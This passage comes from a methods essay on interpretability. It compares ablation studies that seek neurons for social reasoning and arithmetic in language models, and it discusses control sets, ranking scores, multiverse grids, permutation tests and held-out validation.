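| Accuracy of intact models | Not stated | Above chance on every social and pragmatic dataset used | At least 60% on every task used |
| Result | Top units no more damaging than controls | Social units slightly more damaging than controls overall | Ten times more damage within a domain than across domains |

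### Hard sums, easy sums and false photographs

In a false-belief story, someone leaves an object in one place and does not see another person move it. The question is where the first person will look for it. In a false-photograph story, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both require keeping track of outdated information, but only the false-belief story involves a mind. For mathematics, Jamaa and colleagues contrasted addition and subtraction problems using numbers between 100 and 200 with problems using numbers between 1 and 20.

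Silencing the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than silencing random units or the bottom 1%. On MATH, a collection of 4,914 multiple-choice problems, silencing the bottom 1% did significantly more damage than silencing the top 1% or random units. Silencing the arithmetic units also lowered accuracy on all three sets of false-belief questions more than silencing the social units did.

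The signed score may explain the result for the bottom units. Jamaa and colleagues describe these as the least active units, but under their score they are the ones that respond more strongly to the comparison prompts, which here are also arithmetic. Ablating units that respond more strongly to easy sums might well lower performance on a mathematics test. A unit that carries out addition in the same way for small and large numbers would be in neither the top nor the bottom set.

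Prompt length may also have contributed to this result. Large numbers often take more tokens than small ones, either because they are written in words or because the tokeniser splits them into digits. If activations are averaged over tokens, a unit that is very active only at the first token will therefore have a higher mean on easy sums, because their prompts are shorter. If its activation there hardly varies between prompts, this difference is also very consistent and gives the unit a strongly negative t. The bottom set could then contain several units with extreme activations, and zeroing those can damage a model badly. This is only a hypothesis, since Jamaa and colleagues report neither prompt lengths nor the activations of the selected units.

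The social ranking has a different problem because it uses only ten stories of each kind. If most units did not distinguish the two kinds of story, the cut-off for the top 1% would be a t of about 2.6. A unit whose mean activations for the two kinds differed by one standard deviation would reach this cut-off only about 40% of the time. With a hundred stories of each kind, it would almost always be selected. Many of the supposed social units may therefore have been selected by chance, and ablating those should do about as much damage as ablating random units.

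The greater damage to social test performance from ablating the arithmetic units is hard to interpret for another reason. A contrast between hard and easy problems is meant to find units for demanding tasks in general. Following a long story with several characters is demanding, so some damage to social reasoning would be expected if the contrast worked as intended. Jamaa and colleagues also did not test whether social units matter less than arithmetic units for mathematics, so the experiment cannot show or rule out a double dissociation.

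### Eight ways of finding social units

Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each of 14 conditions, based on stories that had worked in brain-imaging studies. The four groups of stories concern false beliefs and desires, deceit and irony, games about dividing money, and moral responsibility. The researchers derived eight localisers by contrasting social with non-social conditions in different ways.

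They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to understand hints, irony and other meanings that a speaker does not state. They made six predictions about silencing the social units. The next table gives the estimates on a log-odds scale, averaged over models and localisers. An effect of 0.1 on this scale changes accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

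| Prediction | Effect (95% interval) | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind gets worse | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| It gets worse than with control units silenced | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Pragmatic reasoning gets worse | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| It gets worse than with control units silenced | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| General language does not get worse | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
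| Pragmatic reasoning suffers more than general language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

Five of the six predictions held, but the evidence for special social units is weak. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that ablating the control units did about three quarters as much damage to theory of mind as ablating the social units. The difference of 0.06 amounts to at most 1.5 percentage points. The fifth prediction counts as a success only because the interval for general language includes zero. That interval also includes 0.25, the estimated damage to theory of mind, so the ablation may have damaged language just as much.

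The small excess also comes almost entirely from one localiser. For theory of mind, the excess over the control was 0.49 for the localiser based on games, and 0.27 and 0.14 for two versions of the one based on beliefs and desires. For the other five it was slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.04. The average of all eight is 0.07, but without the games localiser it is 0.01. For pragmatic reasoning, leaving out the games localiser also lowers the average excess from 0.07 to 0.01.

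The games localiser is also the only one for which silencing the selected units credibly damaged general language performance, by 0.36. Its target and comparison prompts contain the same story and differ only in the question. In one example, the target question is what a player believes about an unfair offer, and the comparison question is how much money the player will have. For models with a chat format, the text before the answer ends in "believes that" in the target prompt and "will now have" in the comparison prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues read the activations at the end of this text. The ranking may therefore have selected units that help to continue with a clause instead of a sum of money, and models use such units for much more than social reasoning.

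A reproducible ranking did not guarantee a causal effect. The units selected by the moral-responsibility localiser distinguished the two kinds of story in at least nine of ten checks on stories left out of the ranking, but silencing them did no more damage than silencing the control units.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which a model must track the contents of several boxes. For most localisers, silencing the social units impaired this ability more than it impaired theory of mind or pragmatic reasoning. Performance on verbal analogies fell less consistently. The selected units may therefore track changing facts, which false-belief stories also require, whether or not those facts involve people.

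### Separate neurons for four domains

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between the top neurons for every pair of their 46 tasks, defined as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They then silenced the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over six models.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
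|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The overall loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Giving each domain equal weight would lower the figure to 19. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers in digits and adding two numbers in words, so they are likely to share neurons.

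Social reasoning has the weakest result. Silencing social neurons did four times as much damage to other social tasks as to tasks in other domains, but the difference was not significant when Han and colleagues tested it by shuffling the domain labels (p = 0.074). Silencing social neurons also damaged social tasks more than silencing other domains' neurons did (7.9 against 3.7 points), but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.146). With only nine social tasks, a real difference of this size could easily miss significance. The neurons for different social tasks did overlap significantly more with each other than with those for other domains.

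The absence of random sets matters less here than it would in the other two studies. The neurons selected for another domain are equally numerous, lie in much the same layers (except those for language) and score highly on the same measure, so they are probably a harder comparison than random neurons would be. Unlike random neurons, they also all matter for some task, as the target neurons do.

Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with other cut-offs. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the approximate overlap of two random sets of the same size.

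| Top share | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The ratio falls as the sets grow. Han and colleagues point out that some of this fall is unavoidable, because large sets overlap by chance. But chance explains little of it, since subtracting the random overlap at 5% raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. The ratio falls mainly because neurons lower in the ranking are less specialised. Even at 0.1%, where the sets for different domains are largely separate, they overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would.

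The ablation results follow the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, the model in which Han and colleagues ran these checks. Silencing 0.05% of neurons lowers performance by 15.0 points in their own domain and 1.2 points in other domains, a ratio of 12.9. Silencing 5% lowers it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. The gap between the two losses grows from 14 to 26 points, so the neurons still matter far more for their own domain, but silencing them now also substantially impairs the others.

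The replacement value affects the size of the losses more. In the main experiment, each silenced neuron takes the value it has on the alternative prompt, which has a different correct answer. This pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. The table compares this method with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Replacement value | Formal neurons: loss on formal tasks | Formal neurons: loss elsewhere | Social neurons: loss on social tasks | Social neurons: loss elsewhere |
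|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative prompt | 32.9 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 8.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Under zero ablation, which the other two studies used, silencing social neurons lowers scores on social tasks by only 0.9 points more than on other tasks. The difference is significant in this model, but a study with fewer tasks or noisier scores would probably miss it. The three studies therefore disagree less about social reasoning than their conclusions suggest. They conflict more clearly on mathematics, where the corresponding difference is 5.5 points even under zero ablation.

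Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so Han and colleagues checked whether the neurons merely reflect what the prompts are about. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity matched the four domains with an agreement of 0.39 at best, compared with 0.78 for grouping by shared neurons, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the much smaller GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, little separation between domains remained once the language tasks were left out. Both results count against vocabulary as the main explanation, although GPT-2 differs from the large models in many other ways that could also explain the weak separation.

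### What could explain the disagreement

The prompts are a strong candidate explanation, because models seem to handle false-belief and false-photograph stories similarly. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared the two kinds of story in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Jamaa and colleagues also tested, and ran some checks in Gemma-2-27B. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the model's run on one story into its run on another and measured how much the model's answer changed. Some heads signal that a belief or a photograph is out of date, and later heads retrieve the answer.

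Many of the same heads were involved in both kinds of story. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs and photographs correlated at 0.76 for detecting outdated information and 0.96 for retrieving the answer. Sahin and colleagues then took 22 heads that mattered for beliefs and shifted their outputs in the direction that marks an outdated photograph. This moved the answers to belief questions by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 from the direction for outdated beliefs. Even a direction from Python programs in which a copied list no longer matches the original moved them by 15.6 logits.

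If coordinates of the residual stream behave like these heads, a contrast between false beliefs and false photographs would leave out most of the units a model needs to answer false-belief questions. It would select units that respond to people or to words such as "thinks", which may matter little for the answer. The null result of Jamaa and colleagues would then be correct in the sense that the model solves these stories without special social units. Sahin and colleagues did not rank units by such a contrast, and they caution that they used only three story templates and that belief-specific mechanisms may exist elsewhere in the model. The same explanation fits the damage to entity tracking that Tsvilodub and colleagues reported.

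"Social" also refers to different abilities in the three studies. Jamaa and colleagues tested only false beliefs. Han and colleagues used nine social tasks, of which three concern emotions, two concern moral or social norms, and only one concerns what somebody believes. That task uses a single sentence about whether a person sees an object. A model could have neurons for emotions and norms but none for false beliefs, in which case both studies would be right.

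For mathematics, the contrast between hard and easy sums is more likely to be the problem, because other methods do find arithmetic units. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identified neurons in late layers that rank highly for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. Silencing these shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while silencing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

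*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar, but spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" used a different circuit from calculating it. Circuits for arithmetic and for grammar largely failed at each other's tasks, whether they contained 2.5% of connections, 5%, or as many as each task needed. Kisako and colleagues note that a low overlap does not prove independence, since a few shared connections may be very important. They tested no social tasks, so their results support separate units for arithmetic and language but leave open whether arithmetic and social reasoning are separate.

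The ranking score could explain part of the conflict too, since only the gradient score reflects a unit's effect on the output. However, Tsvilodub and colleagues also used Welch's t and found an excess for some localisers, so a contrast score does not always fail. They read the last token and had ten times as many stories per condition, and either difference might have helped.

The kind of unit probably matters as well. Zeroing a coordinate of a layer's output is a larger change than zeroing a neuron, so ablating control units does more damage, and a small excess over that damage is harder to detect. In Qwen2.5-72B, 1% of the coordinates is about 6,550 units and 0.1% of the neurons is about 2,370, so the tenfold difference in percentage is a less than threefold difference in number.

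The share of units silenced is a weaker explanation on its own, because Han and colleagues still found losses of 29.0 points within domains and 6.2 across them when they silenced 1% of neurons. The choice of controls cannot explain Jamaa and colleagues' null result, because their top units did not stand out from either random units or the bottom units. It could explain some of Tsvilodub and colleagues' positive result, because their only control was the units with the smallest absolute t. Those units are not a neutral baseline, and silencing random sets might have done more or less damage.

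The way the first study scored answers may have hidden an effect. Jamaa and colleagues required the model to generate the letter of the correct option, so a model that can still work out the answer but no longer follows the format scores no better than one that has lost the ability. They also describe the false-belief questions as a substantial challenge for the intact models. If some of these models scored close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, ablation could not have lowered their accuracy much. The other two studies excluded tasks on which a model performed poorly.

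### An experiment that could decide

The three studies differ in all these respects at once, so nobody can attribute their disagreement to any single difference. All three include Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which makes these models a natural place to start.

A researcher could give these models four kinds of problem: false-belief stories, false-photograph stories, sums to calculate, and the same sums to spell out in words. The researcher should use only problems that the intact models reliably solve. The next step would be to rank the same neurons at the last token by Welch's t and by the gradient score, using the same prompts for both. This gives a social set and an arithmetic set under each score. Zeroing each set on new problems would show whether this harms the set's own function more than zeroing the other set does. With four sets to test, a Holm correction at 5%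 requires at least 79 random sets, which should match the selected ones in size and layer.

| Outcome | Likely explanation of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Only the gradient score gives a double dissociation | The ranking score |
| Both scores give one | The prompts, read position or kind of unit in the first study |
| Neither score gives one | The tasks or replacement values in the study of 46 tasks |

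The false-photograph stories test whether the social set is specific to beliefs. If silencing the set harms performance on them as much as on the false-belief stories, the selected neurons keep track of outdated information in general. A double dissociation from arithmetic would then be real, but it would not show that the model has neurons for reasoning about other minds.

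## Varying the choices together

Most of the checks described so far change one choice at a time. Han and colleagues, for example, changed the cut-off in one check and the replacement value in another. Such checks are enough if the choices act independently, but the ranking, read position and control set probably interact.

The read position affects which neurons rank highest, and the top neurons at one position may lie in more fragile layers than those at another. A control set that is fair for one group of neurons may then be too weak for the other.

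Each of these links has some evidence, though no single experiment covers them all. Said and colleagues selected the layer at which the direction for pleased and annoyed messages was most reproducible. For English messages in one model, this was layer 25 at the last token and layer 12 for the average over tokens. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), a variant of the score that allows for correlations between units selected a different place in the network in all 15 cases (five models with three settings each). *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* reports that late layers are especially sensitive to silencing, a sensitivity that also increases the damage from random sets.

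### One function in 27 cells

The invented model used earlier to compare control sets also illustrates how the choices interact. It has ten layers of 1,000 neurons each, and the function to be localised is subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys on the table are old". Silencing a neuron lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in the first layer and 0.02 points elsewhere. Suppose that it lowers accuracy by another 0.05 points if the neuron is unusually active on all text, and by another 0.1 points if agreement depends on the neuron.

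A researcher ranks neurons by standardised contrast, activation magnitude, or activation times gradient. The read position is the noun ("keys"), the last token before the verb, or the average over tokens. The control sets match the selected set in number only, in number and layer, or in number, layer and usual activity. Each combination of ranking and read position selects 100 neurons, of which $k$ are in the first layer, $h$ are unusually active and $m$ serve the function. A random set contains about ten first-layer neurons and almost none of the other two kinds, so the excess damage is

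$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{over controls matched in number:}\quad & 0.18\,(k-10) + 0.05\,h + 0.1\,m\\
\text{also matched in layer:}\quad & 0.05\,h + 0.1\,m\\
\text{also matched in activity:}\quad & 0.1\,m
\end{aligned}
$$

| Ranking and read position | $k$ | $h$ | $m$ | Excess, number | Excess, and layer | Excess, and activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, noun | 60 | 0 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
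| Contrast, last token | 10 | 0 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Contrast, average | 30 | 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Magnitude, noun | 50 | 80 | 0 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Magnitude, last token | 10 | 80 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Magnitude, average | 20 | 90 | 0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradient, noun | 40 | 20 | 30 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient, last token | 10 | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Gradient, average | 20 | 20 | 35 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

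Suppose that no control set does more than 1 point of damage above the control average, so any excess above 1 beats all the controls. A researcher starts with the contrast ranking at the last token and controls matched in number, and finds an excess of 4.0. Changing only the ranking gives 4.5 or 6.0, changing only the read position gives 9.5 or 4.4, and changing only the controls leaves it at 4.0. All of these are above 1, but seven of the 20 remaining combinations are below it. Changing one choice at a time doesn't reveal these failures because each requires at least two changes. For example, reading at the noun selects many first-layer neurons, but this only matters when the controls are matched by layer.

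Of the 27 cells, 20 are above 1, but this count is misleading because nine of them come from the weakest control, which every selected set beats. With the gradient ranking, every cell is above 1, whatever the read position or control. With the contrast ranking, the cells are above 1 for every control only at the last token. With the magnitude ranking, no cell is above 1 when the controls are equally active. The researcher can conclude that agreement depends on a small group of neurons, which the gradient ranking finds at all three positions and the contrast ranking finds only at the last token.

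If all nine values in the last column were above 1, the choice of ranking and read position would hardly matter. If only one were above 1, that combination might be the only one that finds the right neurons, or the result might be due to chance. Testing the same neurons on new prompts would help to tell which. The researcher could also silence only the neurons in this set that appear in none of the other eight. If those neurons explain why only this combination succeeds, silencing them should cause most of the damage.

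The grid takes less compute than 27 separate experiments because it contains only nine selected sets. All nine can share one group of controls matched in number, but each needs its own group for each of the two stricter kinds of control, which makes 19 groups of control sets.

### The cost of choosing the best cell

A researcher who reported only the largest excess in the table would report 11.2 points, for neurons that have nothing to do with agreement. But even if all the controls were well matched, choosing the best cell would produce false positives by chance. With 27 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the probability of at least one false positive is

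$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75$$

The problem also arises when a researcher tries one combination of choices after another and stops at the first success. In *Multicurious*, a guide to running many analyses of the same data, Short et al. (2026) point out that every decision in an analysis implies further tests that nobody runs and few people correct for.

The cells are not independent, because each selected set appears in three of them and sets from different rankings or read positions may share many neurons. The true probability is therefore lower than 75%. For instance, it would be 37% if the 27 cells behaved like nine independent tests. Dividing the threshold by 27 is valid whether or not the cells are independent, but it requires at least 539 control sets per cell in a rank test and is too strict when the cells overlap heavily.

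A permutation test can take the overlap into account, provided that it repeats the whole selection:

1. Shuffle the labels of the target and comparison prompts.
2. Rank the neurons again in all nine ways, silence the new selected sets, and compare them with newly matched controls.
3. Repeat this 99 times, which gives 100 runs including the real one.
4. Rank the 100 runs within each cell by excess damage, and note each run's best rank in any cell.
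5. Count how many shuffled runs have a best rank at least as good as that of the real run, add one, and divide by 100.

All 27 cells have to be tested after each shuffle of the labels, not just the winning one, because the real result was the best of 27. This would also reveal the problem with the cell that scored 11.2 points. Its ranking by magnitude selects much the same neurons whatever the labels, so the shuffled runs would do about as much damage. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With 20 control sets per group, the grid takes 389 ablations, but the permutation test takes about 37,000, each with a full test of the function.

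The procedure takes much less compute without ablation. The benchmark study mentioned above looked for the place in each of five models where activations differ most between knowledge and reasoning tasks. It repeated the search for all 12,870 ways to split the 16 tasks into two groups of eight. The maximum under the real labels was significant in three of the five models. When the statistic was the accuracy of a probe at the selected place, the result was significant in all five. A permutation test can therefore correct for the search over places, but it doesn't correct for the choice of statistic unless the test includes that choice.

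*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes the same approach for social science. The researchers re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, using all 1,728 combinations of analytic decisions that they considered reasonable. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. Only 37 (about 2%) were significant, less than the 5% that chance alone would produce on average. To test all the results together, they shuffled the hurricanes' names and ran all 1,728 analyses again.

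### Choosing on some prompts and testing on others

Testing on new prompts is simpler than a permutation test. Researchers often rank the neurons on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another. If they also use the second set to choose among the 27 cells, they need a third set, on which they test only the chosen cell, and only once, because the second has already influenced the choice.

To see why, suppose that the true excess is 2 points in every cell and that the choice of test questions adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 27 cells will then show an excess of about 4 on average. On a third set of prompts, the same cell will show an excess of about 2 on average.

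Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this error double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A simulation shown by MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, selected a brain region because it responded more in condition A than in condition D. In the same data, the region also seemed to respond more in A than in B (p < 0.01), although the true difference was zero. The false effect disappeared when the region was selected using independent data.

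In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for single neurons in language models that respond to one concept, such as Paris. In a representative model, the selected neurons separated their concept from other text by about six standard deviations on the data used to select them, but by only about two on new data. For several concepts, they did worse on the new data than neurons selected for a made-up concept.

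Testing on new prompts can't correct for a badly matched control, though. In the invented grid, ablating the first-layer neurons selected at the noun would have a larger effect than ablating random sets from the whole model, however many new sentences were tested.

### Audit rules and a two-by-two experiment

Wu, Zhao and Chen propose four rules for studies that select or change something inside a model:

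1. Select neurons, directions and settings on one part of the data and score them on another.
2. Express the strength of an intervention in units that are comparable between models.
3. Show that the effect is specific, that a control direction reverses it, and that random directions do not produce it.
4. Compare the result with shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals.

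The rule on held-out data would exclude a combination of choices that scored best by chance, and the rule on specificity would exclude a set whose ablation harms all functions. For ablation, comparable units would be controls whose activations change by the same amount, as in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which averages over three random draws. But none of the rules requires controls from the same layers or a second ranking. Only an additional check showed that the asymmetry between Chinese and English neurons depends on the ranking score.

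Their main experiment concerns steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to make a model favour a concept. A common procedure measures steering in raw units, at a fixed layer and strength, by the probability of a single token. This procedure made steering look more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, with the same raw coefficient, the length of the added vector varied across models from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual-stream vector, with no clear relation to model size.

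Wu, Zhao and Chen then varied the units and the settings together, using the same 24 concepts and an improved measure of the effect. They used either raw or normalised units, and either fixed the layer and strength in advance or chose them on held-out concepts. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend with model size. With raw units and fixed settings, the effect rose by 0.22 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.02 to 0.62). With normalised units and settings chosen on held-out concepts, it rose by 0.31 (−2.87 to 4.05). They conclude that the apparent trend arose only when the units, settings and measure were all uncalibrated.

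This is the right kind of design, but the evidence is weak. An interval from −2.87 to 4.05 is compatible with a steep rise or a steep fall. In the main analysis, the same estimate of 0.31 had an interval of −0.11 to 0.73. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the difference to using three test prompts per concept instead of six, but the new interval is about eight times as wide, and halving the number of prompts would ordinarily widen it by a factor of at most 1.4. The four non-significant trends also do not show that the choices matter, since the slopes might all be equal. Testing whether the choices matter would require comparing the slopes with each other and varying the measure as well, which makes eight combinations.

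### Gates and restrictions

Wilam runs nine checks on the prompts and the ranking before using them. Two are gates, and if either fails, the ranking is unusable. The other seven only restrict what the researcher may claim. The table gives the results for Python elements in OpenCoder-1.5B. Shifts are in multiples of the distance between two independent batches of prompts.

| Check | Result | Role |
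|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the target and comparison labels | Real response 10.7 times the 95th percentile of shuffled ones | Gate |
| Compare two halves of the same kind of prompt | Real response 12.8 times the 95th percentile | Gate |
| Draw a second batch of prompts | Median cosine similarity 0.986 | Restricts claims about which neurons matter |
| Use fewer prompts | 56 of 720 are usually enough | Sets a minimum number |
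| Lengthen the prompts | Eight statements are sensitive | Restricts comparisons between lengths |
| Change the mix of names and surrounding code | Median shift of 2.34 | Restricts comparisons between kinds of code |
| Check the width of the intervals | Too narrow by a factor above 1.5 for 33 of 188 elements | Widens intervals |
| Compare neighbouring constructs in the two kinds of prompt | Their shares differ by 19 to 68 percentage points, against a limit of 15 | Restricts claims about the element alone |
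| Change the minimum spread allowed | Shift of at most 0.035 | Restricts claims about neurons with tiny spreads |

The gates would catch a ranking that only picks up noise. The check on neighbouring constructs found that the target prompts for `with` and `for` also differ from the comparison prompts in their surrounding code. Correcting for this shifts the result by 5.50 for `with` and 2.95 for `for`, more than redrawing the prompts does. But all nine checks concern the ranking, so a set full of fragile first-layer neurons could pass every one of them and still beat an unfair control.

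Wilam also reports that some activations had been matched to the wrong prompts. Wilam reran four checks after finding the mistake, and the median share of length-sensitive neurons fell from 3.9% to 2.4%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the study of capital cities and film riddles, also records its corrections. Its author wrote down definitions and decision rules before each step and listed every later change. One correction stopped counting exact ties as changed answers and excluded questions whose answers the full set could not change. This lowered the number of Qwen questions with disjoint subsets from four to three.

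Such a log records how many attempts preceded a result, which held-out prompts alone do not show, but it does not make the controls stronger. This study drew only one random set per question, so the rank test can't give a $p$-value below 50% for any single question, although the 32 two-step questions together are much more informative. Cavus and colleagues propose their five checks on hallucination neurons as a minimum standard, but the checks mainly test whether a selected set is unique.

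Li and Subramani came closest to a full grid for ablation, combining two rankings, several cut-offs, and zero and mean ablation. Their strictest cut-off selected only units in the top 10% for every example, and no neurons met it. They did not vary the read position or how closely random controls match the selected set. No published ablation study seems to vary the ranking, the read position and the control set together.

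### Released neurons with an undisclosed ranking

A grid also depends on what other researchers can reproduce. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B has separate sets of neurons for abstract patterns, such as the tipping point, and for topics, such as ecology. The model reads a text and names its pattern and subject. Silencing the tipping-point neurons makes it name a different pattern but, in the examples shown, usually the same subject. Silencing the topic neurons has the opposite effect.

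Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. Nordfors compares each set with a random one that has at least as many neurons in every layer, a better control than many studies use. Silencing the neurons for another pattern also left the original pattern intact on ten English texts. Nordfors has released the neuron sets, the texts and the code, so anyone can repeat the ablation.

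However, the paper does not explain how the neurons were scored. It describes only the cut-off, which takes the highest-scoring neurons in each layer until they account for about half of the total weight. Other researchers can draw stricter controls for the released sets, which corresponds to moving along one row of the invented grid, but without the scoring method they can't tell which row they are in or reconstruct the other eight rows.

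The paper also shows 14 texts chosen after testing. Nordfors acknowledges that these are cases in which the subject survived, and that this was less common than losing the pattern, but gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate how often a clean separation occurs. Some of the chosen cases are also debatable. For example, when the tipping-point neurons were silenced, the model described a text about collapsing ecosystems as "Ecological Nonsense", which Nordfors counts as keeping the subject. Using the released sets to test new texts and count every outcome would be more convincing than more examples.

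### Which cells should count

One objection to the grid is that some of its cells are wrong for the question and should not count as much as the others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) make this argument about psychology in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. If an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and the other 31 can hide a real effect. Likewise, in a grid of three choices with three options each, only one of the 27 cells could be justified.

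They distinguish decisions whose options are equivalent, decisions with a better option, and decisions where nobody knows whether one option is better. In the invented grid, the choice of control set has a better option because some layers are more fragile than others. The choice of read position also has one when the model carries out a function at a single word. For a function such as social reasoning, the best position is uncertain, so a researcher should try several and present the comparison as exploratory. Contrast and gradient scores measure different things, and an average of their results would measure neither.

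The objection is right, and Simonsohn and colleagues also leave out analyses they consider invalid. But researchers have to fix their reasons for excluding analyses before they know the results, because it is easy to find a reason to exclude a cell that has failed. Suppose a researcher excludes the magnitude ranking, the average over tokens and the controls matched only in number. Six of the eight remaining cells are above 1. If the researcher also drops the noun, arguing that agreement is only complete at the verb, the four cells left all succeed. If the researcher instead drops the last token, arguing that traces of the noun may have faded by then, two of the four cells left fail. Both reasons sound plausible, so only a plan written in advance can show that the researcher did not choose between them by looking at the table.
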